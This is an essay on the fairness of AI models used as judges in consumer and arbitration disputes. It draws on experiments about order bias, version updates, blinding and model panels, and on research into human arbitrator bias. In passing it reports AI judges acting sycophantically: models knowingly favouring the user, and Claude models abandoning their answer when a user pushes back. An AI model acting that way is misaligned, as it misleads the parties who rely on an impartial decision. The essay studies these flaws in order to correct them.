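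The written reasons suggest that the two models interpret the burden of proof differently. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card he hadn't used since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that he had authorised it. Opus 4.7 found a strong case of fraud and ruled for him. Opus 4.8 agreed that Lemon's defence was weak, but held that the customer still had to prove his claim. Because the money had gone to a legitimate payment processor, Opus 4.8 considered a data breach elsewhere a better explanation than a failure by Lemon.

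Results that favour one side do not by themselves show partiality. An adjudicator who demands more proof from whoever brings a claim will rule for companies more often when customers bring the claims, even if she would be just as strict with a company that sued a customer. Ast and his colleagues say the same strictness explains the one change in a customer's favour. Nobody knows how many of the 99 customers deserved to win, because the jurors' verdicts are also opinions and could be wrong.

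Opus 4.8 also read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour, which is harder to defend because it reverses the usual rule for standard terms. The law determines who has to prove what, so a model shouldn't apply its own default. US law, for example, makes a bank prove that its customer authorised a disputed electronic transfer. A tester could state the burden of proof in the instructions and run both versions again, then add cases in which Lemon claims money from a customer. If Opus 4.8 is equally strict with Lemon, its lean probably comes from how it applies the burden of proof, not from a preference for companies.

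The experimenters have an interest in the result. Ast founded Kleros and runs it, George directs its research and Dean sits on its supervisory board. They recommend panels of many models, which they compare to the large juries chosen by lot in ancient Athens. Kleros sells something close to this, so evidence against relying on a single model helps its business. They have published the data, so others can check the counts.

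### When a new version replaces the old one

Opus 4.8 was stricter than its predecessor, but newer models aren't always stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open models that scored research proposals. The study shows how an update can change an AI judge, but it can't show which side of a dispute an update would favour, because a proposal has no opponent.

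| Replacement | Average score on the wider set | Share of the top 30% that changed | Excess over the noise within one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Higher by 0.33 standard deviations | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Lower by 0.11, which could be chance | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Higher by 0.45 | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's average hardly moved because the new version was much harsher on weak proposals and more generous to strong ones, and these two large changes nearly cancelled out. Similarly, a company's win rate could stay at 86% after an update while different customers won.

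Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote reasons specific to each proposal, so someone who read only the reasons could easily have missed the failure. Giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same summary of the facts hardly narrowed the gap between the versions, which suggests that they differed in how they judged the proposals rather than in the information they had about them.

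Zhang and Yang also compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, which was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations on the wider set. In 33% of cases, only one of the two versions gave the proposal a passing score.

One proposed test uses about 200 calls on texts of known quality before any switch to a new version of an AI judge. The tester checks whether the new version can still tell good texts from bad, then whether its rankings differ from the old version's by more than noise would explain. If it passes both checks and only the general level of its scores has moved, adjusting the scores is enough. An AI judge that only names a winner has no scores to adjust, so an institution could instead run closed disputes through both versions several times and count the changes in each direction. If the update shifts results towards one kind of party, the institution should find out why before it uses the new version.

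### Arbitrators whom one side appoints

Parties to human arbitration have long had influence over who decides their case. In large international cases, each side typically appoints one arbitrator and a third chairs the tribunal. An appointee may lean towards the appointing side because that side picked someone who already held favourable views (a selection effect) or because the appointment itself created loyalty (an affiliation effect).

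Past cases can't easily show whether appointment by a party biases an arbitrator, because parties don't choose arbitrators at random. In *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, Puig and Strezhnev (2017) therefore ran an experiment in which professional arbitrators read about an invented case and said how the parties should share its costs. The researchers randomly told each arbitrator either that one of the parties had appointed them or that the appointment was blind, meaning the arbitrator didn't know who had made it. Among 266 participants, appointment by a party made an arbitrator about 20 percentage points more likely to shift costs to the other side (Puig, *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, Wolters Kluwer).

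Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, cites researcher Susan Franck's objection that answering a survey for half an hour differs from working on a case for two or three years. Arbitrators also have more discretion over who pays the costs than over who wins. The experiment is good evidence that an appointment alone can bias an arbitrator, but not that 20% of awards would come out differently.

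Albert Jan van den Berg found that in real disputes between investors and states, nearly all dissenting opinions by party-appointed arbitrators favoured the side that had appointed them. In Puig's data, 35 of 54 such opinions favoured the appointing side, 19 were unclear and none went against it.

Rogers objects that both researchers counted every separate opinion as a dissent, including some that agreed with the result. She also points out that only 22% of van den Berg's cases and about 16% of Puig's had a separate opinion. Her objections weaken the claim that most appointees act as partisans, but they don't explain the split of 35 to 0. If appointees had no lean, a dissent would be as likely to come from the winner's appointee as from the loser's, and the probability that all 35 would come from the loser's would be about one in 34 billion. The lean could still come entirely from how parties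 select their appointees. The dissenters were also outvoted, so their dissents don't show that the lean changed any result.

Rogers defends party appointment by arguing that an arbitrator who takes one side's case seriously can stop a tribunal from agreeing too quickly. Each appointee also offsets the other. This defence doesn't apply when a company names a single model in its standard terms, because the company has in effect appointed the whole tribunal.

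Blind appointment removes the affiliation effect only while the arbitrator can't guess who made the appointment. Blinding a model is easy, since its instructions can leave out who chose it and who pays for it. Selection is the greater danger, because a company can run its own closed disputes through ten models, which it could never do with human arbitrators, and pick the model that favours it most.

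### Repeat players

A company that arbitrates often may have an advantage over a customer who does so once. *Employment Arbitration* (Lisa Blomgren Amsler, 1997, publishing as Lisa Bingham) gives early evidence from 270 US arbitration awards made in 1993 and 1994. It compares employers with several cases in the sample to employers with one. Employees who won against a one-time employer recovered 48% of what they had claimed, while those who won against a repeat employer recovered 11%.

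*An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) examined 1,213 awards that AAA arbitrators made under procedures written by employers. Employees won 31.6% of cases against one-time employers and 16.9% against repeat employers. The average award, counting losses as zero, was $40,546 against one-time employers and $16,134 against repeat employers. In cases against repeat employers, employees won 12.0% of the time if the arbitrator heard more than one case involving that employer, and 18.6% otherwise.

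These gaps don't prove that arbitrators favour their regular customers. Large employers can afford better lawyers and may treat their staff more fairly. They may also settle the claims they expect to lose, leaving mostly weak ones for arbitration. Hill supports this last explanation in *Due Process at Low Cost* (2003), a study of 200 AAA awards. Repeat employers with an in-house complaints programme won 19 of 25 cases, while those without one won 5 of 9, about the same rate as employers in general. Hill read the awards in those 25 cases and judged that 14 of the claims had no merit.

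Settlement is a plausible cause, but nine cases are too few to establish it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one between 19 of 25 and 5 of 9 about 40% of the time. Hill found only two instances of an employer meeting the same arbitrator again, too few to tell whether such meetings matter.

Later studies disagree on that point. Colvin and Gough (2015) examined 2,802 awards and again found that employers did better before an arbitrator they had used more than once. A study summarised in Disputing's *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution* found that employees did worse against the employers that arbitrated most often, but that meeting the same arbitrator again made no difference. Employer size may explain part of the disagreement. An employer with fifty cases is far more likely to draw the same arbitrator twice than one with two cases, and is also more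 likely to have a good complaints programme.

A better test compares arbitrators who were available for the same case. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) makes this comparison in about 5,000 disputes between US investors and their financial advisers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which runs these arbitrations, draws a random list of candidates, and each side strikes out a limited number. Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones. The strength of the claim can't explain this, because all the candidates on a list were available for the same case. If both sides knew the candidates equally well, a record of favouring the industry shouldn't improve a candidate's chances.

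The choice of arbitrator also affects how much customers are awarded. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on a typical claim of $240,000. The firms' advantage grew with their experience of arbitration and shrank when the customer's lawyer specialised in it.

Egan and colleagues then built a model of the market and estimated that average awards would rise by about $60,000 if neither side took part in selecting arbitrators. About 60% of the increase would come from removing the firms' advantage in striking names, and the other 40% from removing the arbitrators' incentive to favour firms. Arbitrators are paid only if they are selected, and only the firms can recognise a consumer-friendly record, so each arbitrator has a reason to be slightly friendlier to firms than the others are. Even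 a well-informed customer can't avoid this, since it affects every name on the list.

Developers who sell AI judges to companies would face the same incentive. They wouldn't need to rig a model, because they will learn which versions sell if companies keep buying whichever version rules for them more often.

### Random assignment, disclosure and removal

Many courts assign cases at random to keep parties from choosing their judge. In 2021, more than a fifth of new US patent lawsuits went to one judge in Waco, Texas, because plaintiffs could choose his courthouse and he was the only judge there. The following year, the chief judge of the district ordered the court to distribute patent cases filed in Waco randomly among twelve judges.

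Where the parties choose the adjudicator, the law relies on disclosure. In *Commonwealth Coatings v. Continental Casualty* (1968), the US Supreme Court set aside an award even though nobody accused the supposedly neutral arbitrator of actual bias. It did so because one side had paid him about $12,000 in consulting fees over several years and the other side didn't know.

The best-known standards for international cases are the International Bar Association's *Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest in International Arbitration* (2024). They aren't binding law, but tribunals and courts often consult them. They apply a different test to disclosure than to removal:

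- An arbitrator must disclose any facts that might raise doubts about their impartiality "in the eyes of the parties". If in doubt, the arbitrator should disclose.
- An arbitrator must withdraw if a reasonable outsider who knew the facts would think it likely that something other than the merits may influence the decision.

The disclosure test is deliberately the broader one, so that the parties can judge for themselves. An arbitrator who discloses a tie therefore isn't admitting a conflict, and one who fails to disclose a tie isn't automatically disqualified. The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in *Halliburton v Chubb* (2020). An arbitrator hadn't told one side that the other, an insurer, had appointed him in a second case about the same oil-rig explosion. The court held that he should have disclosed the appointment, but that a fair-minded observer wouldn't have seen a real possibility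 of bias.

The International Bar Association (IBA) sorts common situations into coloured lists. Arbitrators must disclose situations on the orange list but not those on the green list. Situations on the red list involve a conflict, which the parties can sometimes accept if they know all about it, but they can never accept an arbitrator who is also a party. The IBA stresses that the general tests prevail over the lists.

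A party challenges an arbitrator by asking the institution or a court to remove them. Under the guidelines, a party has 30 days to object after learning of a possible conflict, and it is treated as knowing any facts that a reasonable enquiry would have revealed. The deadline prevents a party from saving its objection until it knows whether it has lost. A party can also use a challenge tactically, to delay a case or to deprive its opponent of a preferred arbitrator.

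### How disclosure can fail

Disclosure doesn't help people who can't act on it, and it can make the problem worse. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005), advisers helped other participants estimate the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. They suggested about $20 on average when this was kept secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. The participants they advised allowed for the bias, but not enough, so their estimates were less accurate with disclosure than without it. The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate because the others had been warned.

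These were advisers rather than adjudicators, and the participants couldn't replace them. A party to an arbitration can object to an arbitrator, but benefits only if it knows what to object to. In the model by Egan and colleagues, letting both sides strike more arbitrators would lower uninformed customers' awards. Doubling arbitrators' pay, which some had proposed to help customers, would lower the average award by $45,000 because it would give arbitrators more reason to please the firms.

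Telling the customer who ordered the boots that "Claude Opus 4.8" will decide her case could fail in the same way. The name means little to her, but the shop's lawyers can run their reply through that model fifty times and keep the wording that wins most often.

Publishing results reduces this gap in knowledge. Colvin could do his study only because California overrides the usual confidentiality and requires arbitration providers to publish the employer, the arbitrator and the amounts claimed and awarded. Companies can read these figures too, but those that arbitrate often already have their own records, so they learn less from publication.

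### A procedure for an AI judge

Ast and his colleagues propose adapting these human safeguards through approved lists of models, disclosure of the version and a right to challenge it. The order of the steps matters, because each piece of information can help the better-resourced side if it arrives too early. One workable sequence would be:

1. A body independent of both parties and of the developers admits several models to a pool. It publishes their instructions and their test results, including flip rates and decisions on a common set of disputes.
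2. The parties file all their statements and evidence.
3. The independent body draws one model by lot. It tells both parties the exact version and settings, and any commercial ties between them and the model's developer or operator.
4. Each party has a few days to challenge the model. If a challenge succeeds, the body draws another.
5. The chosen version decides the whole case, and its name goes into the record together with the instructions and settings.

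The instructions have to be public before anyone files, because they state who must prove what. Drawing the model only after filing prevents the shop from tailoring its reply to one model, although it can still test replies on every model in the pool. Fixing the version matters most when software splits a case into steps, because an update between steps could mean that one version summarises the evidence and another decides on it.

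The American Arbitration Association publishes a technical overview and numbered release notes for its AI Arbitrator. A release number identifies the tool, but the record should also name the underlying model, which a supplier may update on a different schedule.

Disclosure of commercial ties should cover more than shareholdings. If the shop's parent company spends millions a year with the developer, the customer should know, just as the losing side in *Commonwealth Coatings* should have known about the consulting fees. Developers may object that their instructions or contracts are confidential. Under the IBA's guidelines, an arbitrator whose duty of secrecy prevents a necessary disclosure must decline the appointment. The same rule would keep a developer that won't disclose its ties out of the pool.

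The 30-day rule needs more care. A company can easily test a model within a month, but for someone seeking a $180 refund, a reasonable enquiry probably means reading the notice. That person should lose the right to object only if the notice plainly stated the facts behind the objection.

Drawing the model by lot can give two customers with identical claims different results, as happens with human judges. In the Lemon cases, customers won 14% of the time before Opus 4.7, 5% before Opus 4.8 and 3% before ChatGPT 5.5. An equal draw among the three would give customers a 7.4% win rate on average and prevent Lemon from choosing ChatGPT 5.5. With models, the independent body can narrow the differences in advance by stating the burden of proof precisely and leaving out any model that still decides very differently from the rest. Combining the votes of several models is another option, but it has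 its own weaknesses.

### Where the comparison with arbitrators breaks down

A human arbitrator knows who has paid them and can withdraw, but a model has no reliable information about its developer's contracts. The few Claude models that mentioned a conflict of interest did so only sometimes. The duty to disclose therefore has to fall on the developer and the institution that runs the model.

The test for removal also works differently for a model, because a swap test can show whether something other than the merits influences its decisions. Taken literally, the test would disqualify most of the models in Suttle and Lillis's trials, so institutions will need a threshold. For instance, they could allow a model to serve only if its measured lean, after any correction, is below a published limit. They should set that limit before they see which models pass.

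A single model also applies its lean to every case, whereas random assignment spreads cases over judges with different leanings. If Lemon had 10,000 disputes like the 99 in the experiment, customers would win about 900 fewer of them after Opus 4.8 replaced Opus 4.7. Those customers would all lose for the same reason, starting the day of the update, without having had a chance to contest the change.

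A successful challenge to a model can also affect other parties' cases. If a customer proves that a model favours whichever side it reads second, everyone whose side that version read first has the same complaint, whereas removing an arbitrator with a tie to one party normally affects only that party's cases. The institution that runs the model therefore has a strong financial reason to reject the challenge, so someone else should decide it. The replacement must use a different underlying model, which a different service name does not guarantee.

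## Technical corrections: swapping, blinding and panels

If a party gets a biased model removed, the replacement may also be biased. An institution can instead keep an imperfect model and change what the model reads, or accept a result only when several decisions agree on it.

### Deciding in both orders

The simplest correction for an order effect is to randomize the order of the statements in each dispute. Over many cases, neither customers nor shops then benefit from a model's preference for the side it reads second. But the customer who ordered the boots can still lose because the model happened to read the shop's statement second.

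Swapping protects a party from losing because of the order in which the two sides are presented. The model decides the dispute in both orders, and the result counts only if the same party wins both times. This doubles the number of calls to the model and leaves some disputes without a winner.

An institution that can see the model's probabilities could average them instead. Suppose the customer has a 40% chance of winning when the model reads her statement first and a 70% chance when it reads hers second. The average is 55%, so she wins. If being second helps both sides equally, averaging cancels the effect of the order. But 55% is still close to even, and rewording one sentence might reverse the result.

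Agreement between the two orders is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that guessed at random would pick the same party in both orders half the time. If swapping changes the winner in 20% of disputes, the model may be guessing in as many as 40% of them, since half of those guesses would pass the check.

When a comparison flips, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends declaring a tie or sending the case to a human. A tie is fine for ranking chatbots, but in a dispute the closest equivalent is to split the $180. If the only question is whether the parcel came, a split gives both sides the wrong amount.

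Using the burden of proof to decide cases where a model's verdict is unstable always produces a winner, but the burden was designed for evenly balanced evidence, and a verdict can also be unstable because the model misread the parcel log. The burden doesn't settle what a contract term means, either. In Suttle and Lillis's trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its winner 18% of the time, so this rule would have decided nearly a fifth of those cases for whichever side didn't have to prove its claim. When customers have the burden, a company would gain from choosing an unstable model.

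A human decision is therefore the better default. The institution can apply the burden of proof when both runs list the same factual question as undecided, such as whether the courier went to the right street.

Soumik (2026) measured how swapping the order of answers affects accuracy. Five models compared chatbot answers, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. On 400 ordinary pairs, swapping raised agreement with human ratings by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, and only the largest gain was statistically significant. On about 200 pairs in which the worse answer looked more attractive, swapping lowered accuracy for all five models, by 1.5 to 11.1 points.

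Soumik concludes that swapping discards correct verdicts and advises against it when the stakes are high. This advice seems wrong for adjudication, because a court should want to know which verdicts depend on the order. When the order changes the winner, one of the two verdicts is correct, so a single run is right about half the time by luck. Treating the conflicting verdicts as a tie, and counting the tie as an error, removes that luck. GPT-4o's loss of 11 points suggests that the order affected roughly 22% of its verdicts.

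### What an "equal" option changes

Letting a model call two sides equal may help it avoid picking arbitrary winners. Zarei and colleagues tested this in their November 2026 study of news summaries, using four models and two page layouts. The "equal" option reduced outright reversals in seven of the eight combinations of model and layout. But total disagreement between the two orders, which also counts cases where the model declared a tie in only one order, rose in six.

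The option worked much better when the model first wrote an analysis of each summary on four criteria, such as consistency and fluency, and then compared the summaries on each criterion. Adding both the option and the written analysis cut disagreement by 44% to 65% relative to judging each criterion without them. Judging each criterion without them was often less stable than just asking which summary was better. Compared with just asking that question, the full procedure reduced disagreement in seven of the eight combinations and raised it from 28% to 36% in the other.

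Much of the new consistency came from ties. With both the written analysis and the "equal" option, the models rated the summaries equal in both orders in 51% to 67% of comparisons and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. With the written analysis but no "equal" option, they picked the same winner in 37% to 73%. The summaries were very similar and nearly the same length, so many of the ties may have been correct, but the study has no human ratings to check this.

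Disagreement was highest on informativeness, with a median of 43%, compared with 4% for fluency. To judge informativeness, the model had to compare which important facts each summary kept. Deciding a dispute looks more like that than like judging fluency, so an institution shouldn't expect the improvement on fluency to carry over to disputes.

In the boots case, a version of the option suited to adjudication would let the model answer "not proved" on a single question, such as whether the parcel arrived. If the model gave that answer in both orders, the burden of proof would apply.

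### Hiding who the parties are

Blinding removes the irrelevant fact before the model can use it.

Christian and Mazor, who used 60 disputes to measure favouritism towards the user, also wrote 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and varied the person's race and gender. They compared each answer with the model's blind answer, which it gave to the same case without those facts. The table shows the average distance between the two in log-odds, so an answer that matched the blind one would score zero.

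| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full case, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Instruction not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Instruction to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Instruction to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Full case, then a redacted copy to use instead | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. The first three reduced some of the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black applicants. Some preferences reversed. In one scholarship case, GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men, but when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured women more strongly than it had favoured men.

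The method that worked, which Christian and Mazor call self-blinding, lets the model send a prompt to a fresh copy of itself. The model rewrites the case without the biasing fact, receives the copy's answer and then gives its own. When the researchers supplied a properly redacted prompt, the final answers were closer to the blind answers than with no instruction, and no significant bias towards any group remained.

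The models were less reliable when they had to start the process themselves. GPT-4.1 consulted a copy of itself in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and almost never when told not to discriminate. Under the first instruction, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of the prompts it wrote, and Qwen left them in 78%.

For the disputes, the blind copy read about "Person D" and "Person Q" instead of the user and an opponent. This reduced favouritism towards the user far more than instructions did, but did not eliminate it. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor describe the models as sometimes knowingly sycophantic. An institution can avoid the problem by letting the blind copy decide and never asking the informed one.

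Blinding should also cover appearance. Four of the five models Soumik tested chose a version with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers did so 57% of the time. The longer text also had an advantage in the summary study, where it won 74% of decided comparisons before the researchers equalised the lengths and 57% afterwards. Plain text and a common word limit would remove some of the advantage of a lawyer's polished reply.

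### What blinding does to human decisions

The evidence on people also favours withholding facts over asking people to ignore them, but blinding doesn't always help the group it is meant to protect. Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin (2017) had two groups of reviewers assess the same papers for a computer science conference. Those who could see the authors' names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors or from top universities.

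Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse (2000) found that a screen helped women advance in some rounds of orchestra auditions in the United States. But their estimates were imprecise, and they found the opposite in one round.

In a French experiment with anonymous résumés, Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon (2015) found that anonymity widened the gap in interview rates between minority candidates and others. The firms had volunteered, and may previously have made allowances for candidates from disadvantaged backgrounds. Similarly, a blinded adjudicator can't make allowances for a customer who is writing in her second language. Any help for such people has to come before the blinding, for instance with drafting their statements.

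### How identity leaks back

Text can still reveal things about a person after their name is removed. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested whether a model could infer users' gender and country from chat histories without any explicit statements about their identity. The model scored 0.76 for gender and 0.86 for country on a scale where 1 is perfect. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.52 and 0.26.

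Facts about roles and relationships are especially hard to hide. In a small test in *LLM-Redactor* (2026), the subject was still identifiable in at least 95% of 20 texts after software had removed names or rephrased the text. One subject was a senior executive whose spouse worked at a competitor. A small language model judged whether subjects were identifiable, so the exact rate means little.

However, *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) cites research on Swiss court decisions which found that models posed little risk of re-identifying people in well-anonymised cases. Identifying a person is much harder than guessing her sex or origin, though, and a guess is enough to bias a decision.

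In the dispute over the boots, the model can always tell which party is the customer, because her role is legally relevant. The style of boot may reveal her sex, but it could be replaced with "the boots" without losing anything the case needs. An institution can look for such details by asking a second model to guess who the parties are and list the words it based its guess on. The institution can then remove those words if the case doesn't depend on them.

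### Warnings, rubrics and longer reasoning

Instructions can help with some problems, but their effects are hard to predict. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, which reports 2025 tests for the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, found that eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. When the answers were labelled "(A)" and "(B)", an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second answer by more than five percentage points. With other labels, the same instruction had different effects. Abstract labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference by four to seven points but often didn't remove it.

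A warning about a specific defect in the evidence can work better. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether models could tell when an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. The models could read about both the old and new standards, and sometimes also received an official-looking record of replacements. In 24 cases, the researchers had deleted the relevant entry, so the record wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

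Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations from the texts alone, but only one with the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine. When warned that the record was incomplete, these three models caught most of the citations they had lost, though the improvement was statistically significant only for Gemini and GPT-5.5. The warning barely helped the smaller Gemma 4. False alarms also returned, because the models went back to judging from the texts.

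This matters when one party has official-looking records and the other doesn't. A general request to be fair gives the model nothing specific to check. If the courier's system is known to mark missing parcels as delivered, the instructions should include that fact, provided both parties have had a chance to dispute it.

Rubrics, which list the criteria for a decision, had little effect on their own in Soumik's study. On ordinary chatbot answers, a five-part rubric changed agreement with human ratings by between −1 and +2.2 percentage points. On the deceptive pairs, it lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy by 8 points.

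Step-by-step reasoning helped some models more. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the deceptive pairs from 74% to 87%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 83.5%. Combining reasoning, a rubric and swapping also left fewer disputes undecided. Claude's ties on ordinary pairs fell from 32.8% with swapping alone to 12.5%, and its agreement with human ratings was 69.5%, up from 58.0% for a single plain run. But the same combination lowered Llama's accuracy on the deceptive pairs from 66.5% to 53.5%.

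Step-by-step reasoning can improve a model's decision without making it independent of an earlier answer it has seen. In the content-rules test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of an earlier system's errors when it neither saw the wrong label nor reasoned step by step. With reasoning, it corrected 37% when the label was hidden and 23% when it was shown. An institution that wants to add an instruction should run closed disputes with and without it, and keep it only if the flip rate falls without a loss of accuracy.

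### What a panel adds

If three adjudicators each err in 15% of cases, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when at least two of them err:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 0.061

The panel errs in about 6% of cases. If all three err in the same cases, the figure stays at 15%.

To model partly correlated errors, suppose the three adjudicators answer as if they were one in a share ρ of cases and err independently in the rest. Then ρ is also the correlation between any two adjudicators' errors, and the panel's error rate is 0.15ρ + 0.061(1 − ρ).

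*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. In the example, that correlation would give the panel an error rate of 11%, less than half the improvement from an independent panel. On the real pairs, the three models were right 92% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time.

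Another way to express the loss is the effective number of judges, n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ], where n is the number of votes and ρ is their average correlation. It measures how much independent information the votes contain, but doesn't predict the panel's accuracy. Ten votes from five small open models, each used with two prompts, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. The votes of the three leading models were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

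*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an even larger loss with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer most often chosen by 100 people counted as correct. The nine votes were worth 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while a majority of independent models with the same error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

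Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer, the nine votes were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, though that estimate is based on treating the people as interchangeable.

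Choosing a panel's models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5% on one set of questions and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. On the first set, however, the panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better than the mixed panel.

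Majority voting doesn't correct a bias that all the models share, even if their errors are independent. If three models each find for the company in 60% of evenly balanced cases and vote independently, their majority does so in about 65%. Voting can also erase a minority view. In the 99 Lemon disputes, one model found for the customer in 14 cases, but the published counts imply that a majority of the three could have done so in at most seven.

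### Panels of human judges

Courts commonly use panels for appeals and serious crimes. In an experiment reported in *Judicial error by groups and individuals*, having more than one person decide a case reduced errors. Counting independent votes was enough in simple cases, but discussion reduced errors further in difficult ones.

Discussion among models is also worth trying, but only after recording their separate votes. In Suttle and Lillis's study, the Claude models often gave up their own answer when the opposing argument was presented as a user's reply, so discussion could produce agreement without improving the decision.

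Evidence from real courts is harder to interpret, because nobody knows which decisions were correct. After a 2012 reform, single judges and three-judge panels in Athens tried drug-trafficking cases at the same time, and a cut-off date determined which of the two tried each defendant. *Is one judging head the same as three* compares 1,723 decisions and finds that single judges were significantly more likely to convict. Halberstam (2016), in *Trial and Error*, finds that larger panels of US state high courts reversed lower courts more often, and interprets this as a sign of worse decisions.

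Human panels can share a bias too. Cohen and Dehejia (2025), in *Judges Judging Judges*, studied more than 400,000 US federal appeals. When presidents of one party had nominated all three judges on a panel, the panel was 3.5 percentage points more likely to reverse a trial judge nominated by a president of the other party.

### One dispute in eight calls

An institution could combine these corrections for the dispute over the boots as follows:

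1. One model replaces the parties' names with random letters throughout the file, converts both statements to plain text and lists every change. The customer and the shop check the result. This takes one call.
2. A different model guesses who the parties are and names the words that gave them away. The institution removes those words if they don't affect the merits. This takes one call.
3. Three models, chosen because their errors overlapped little in tests on closed disputes, each decide the case once in each order. Their instructions say that the shop must prove delivery, and ask for findings on each disputed fact before the winner. This takes six calls.
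4. The customer wins if at least two models find for her in both orders and none finds for the shop in both. The same rule applies to the shop. In any other case, a human decides from the cleaned file without seeing the votes.

If two models find for the customer in both orders and the third finds for whichever side it reads second, the customer gets her $180 back. If the third finds for the shop in both orders, a human decides. A human also decides when at least two models change their winner after the order is swapped. If each model did so in 18% of disputes, independently of the others, this would happen in about 9% of disputes.

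Judging one pair in both orders with Claude Sonnet 4 costs about $0.015, according to Soumik. At that price, the six decisions would cost about 90 cents even if the file were 20 times as long. Repeating each decision once would bring the total to 14 calls and help show whether the order or noise had changed a winner. In either case the model has no stable answer, so the customer doesn't need to know which it was, and the institution can keep the repeats for its own tests.

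## Reasons, human review and appeal

Swapping, blinding and panels are all used before a model has drafted a decision. After that, the losing party can still find an error in the reasons, the human reviewer can refuse to sign the decision, and someone else can decide the case again on appeal.

### Why courts require reasons

If the customer loses the dispute over the boots, she will want to know why the parcel log didn't persuade the adjudicator. Reasons let her check whether the adjudicator considered the log and decide whether to appeal. In *Ruiz Torija v Spain* (1994), the European Court of Human Rights found a hearing unfair because a Spanish court had not answered an argument that could have decided the case.

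Judges also expect writing to improve their decisions. They sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they can't justify the result they had in mind. Liu tested this expectation on Chinese judges in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (2018). His dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), contains an earlier version with details of the main experiment.

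The 145 judges read about a woman who chased three robbers in her car, hit their motorcycle and killed one of them. They had to decide whether this was legitimate self-defence or manslaughter. Some also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day, and that another court would try the bribery separately. One group decided at once, one wrote reasons first, and one had to wait at least a minute before deciding. The table shows the average sentence in years.

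| Procedure | No mention of a bribe | Money was a bribe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Wait at least a minute | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Having judges write reasons first reduced the effect of the bribe by about three-quarters, and so did merely having them wait. The evidence is weak, because each group had only about 20 to 27 judges, the reduction from writing was significant only at the 10% level, and the reduction from waiting narrowly missed that level. Waiting also left the gap in conviction rates almost unchanged.

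In a second case, the defendant was a thief, and some judges learned that he had a recent prior conviction for theft, which Chinese law treats as a reason for a longer sentence. Those judges gave sentences about a year longer under all three procedures. Writing reasons therefore seems to have reduced the effect of the irrelevant fact but not of the relevant one, as impartiality requires.

The published version adds an experiment in which the judges delegated the writing, as many do to their clerks. This reinforced the bias.

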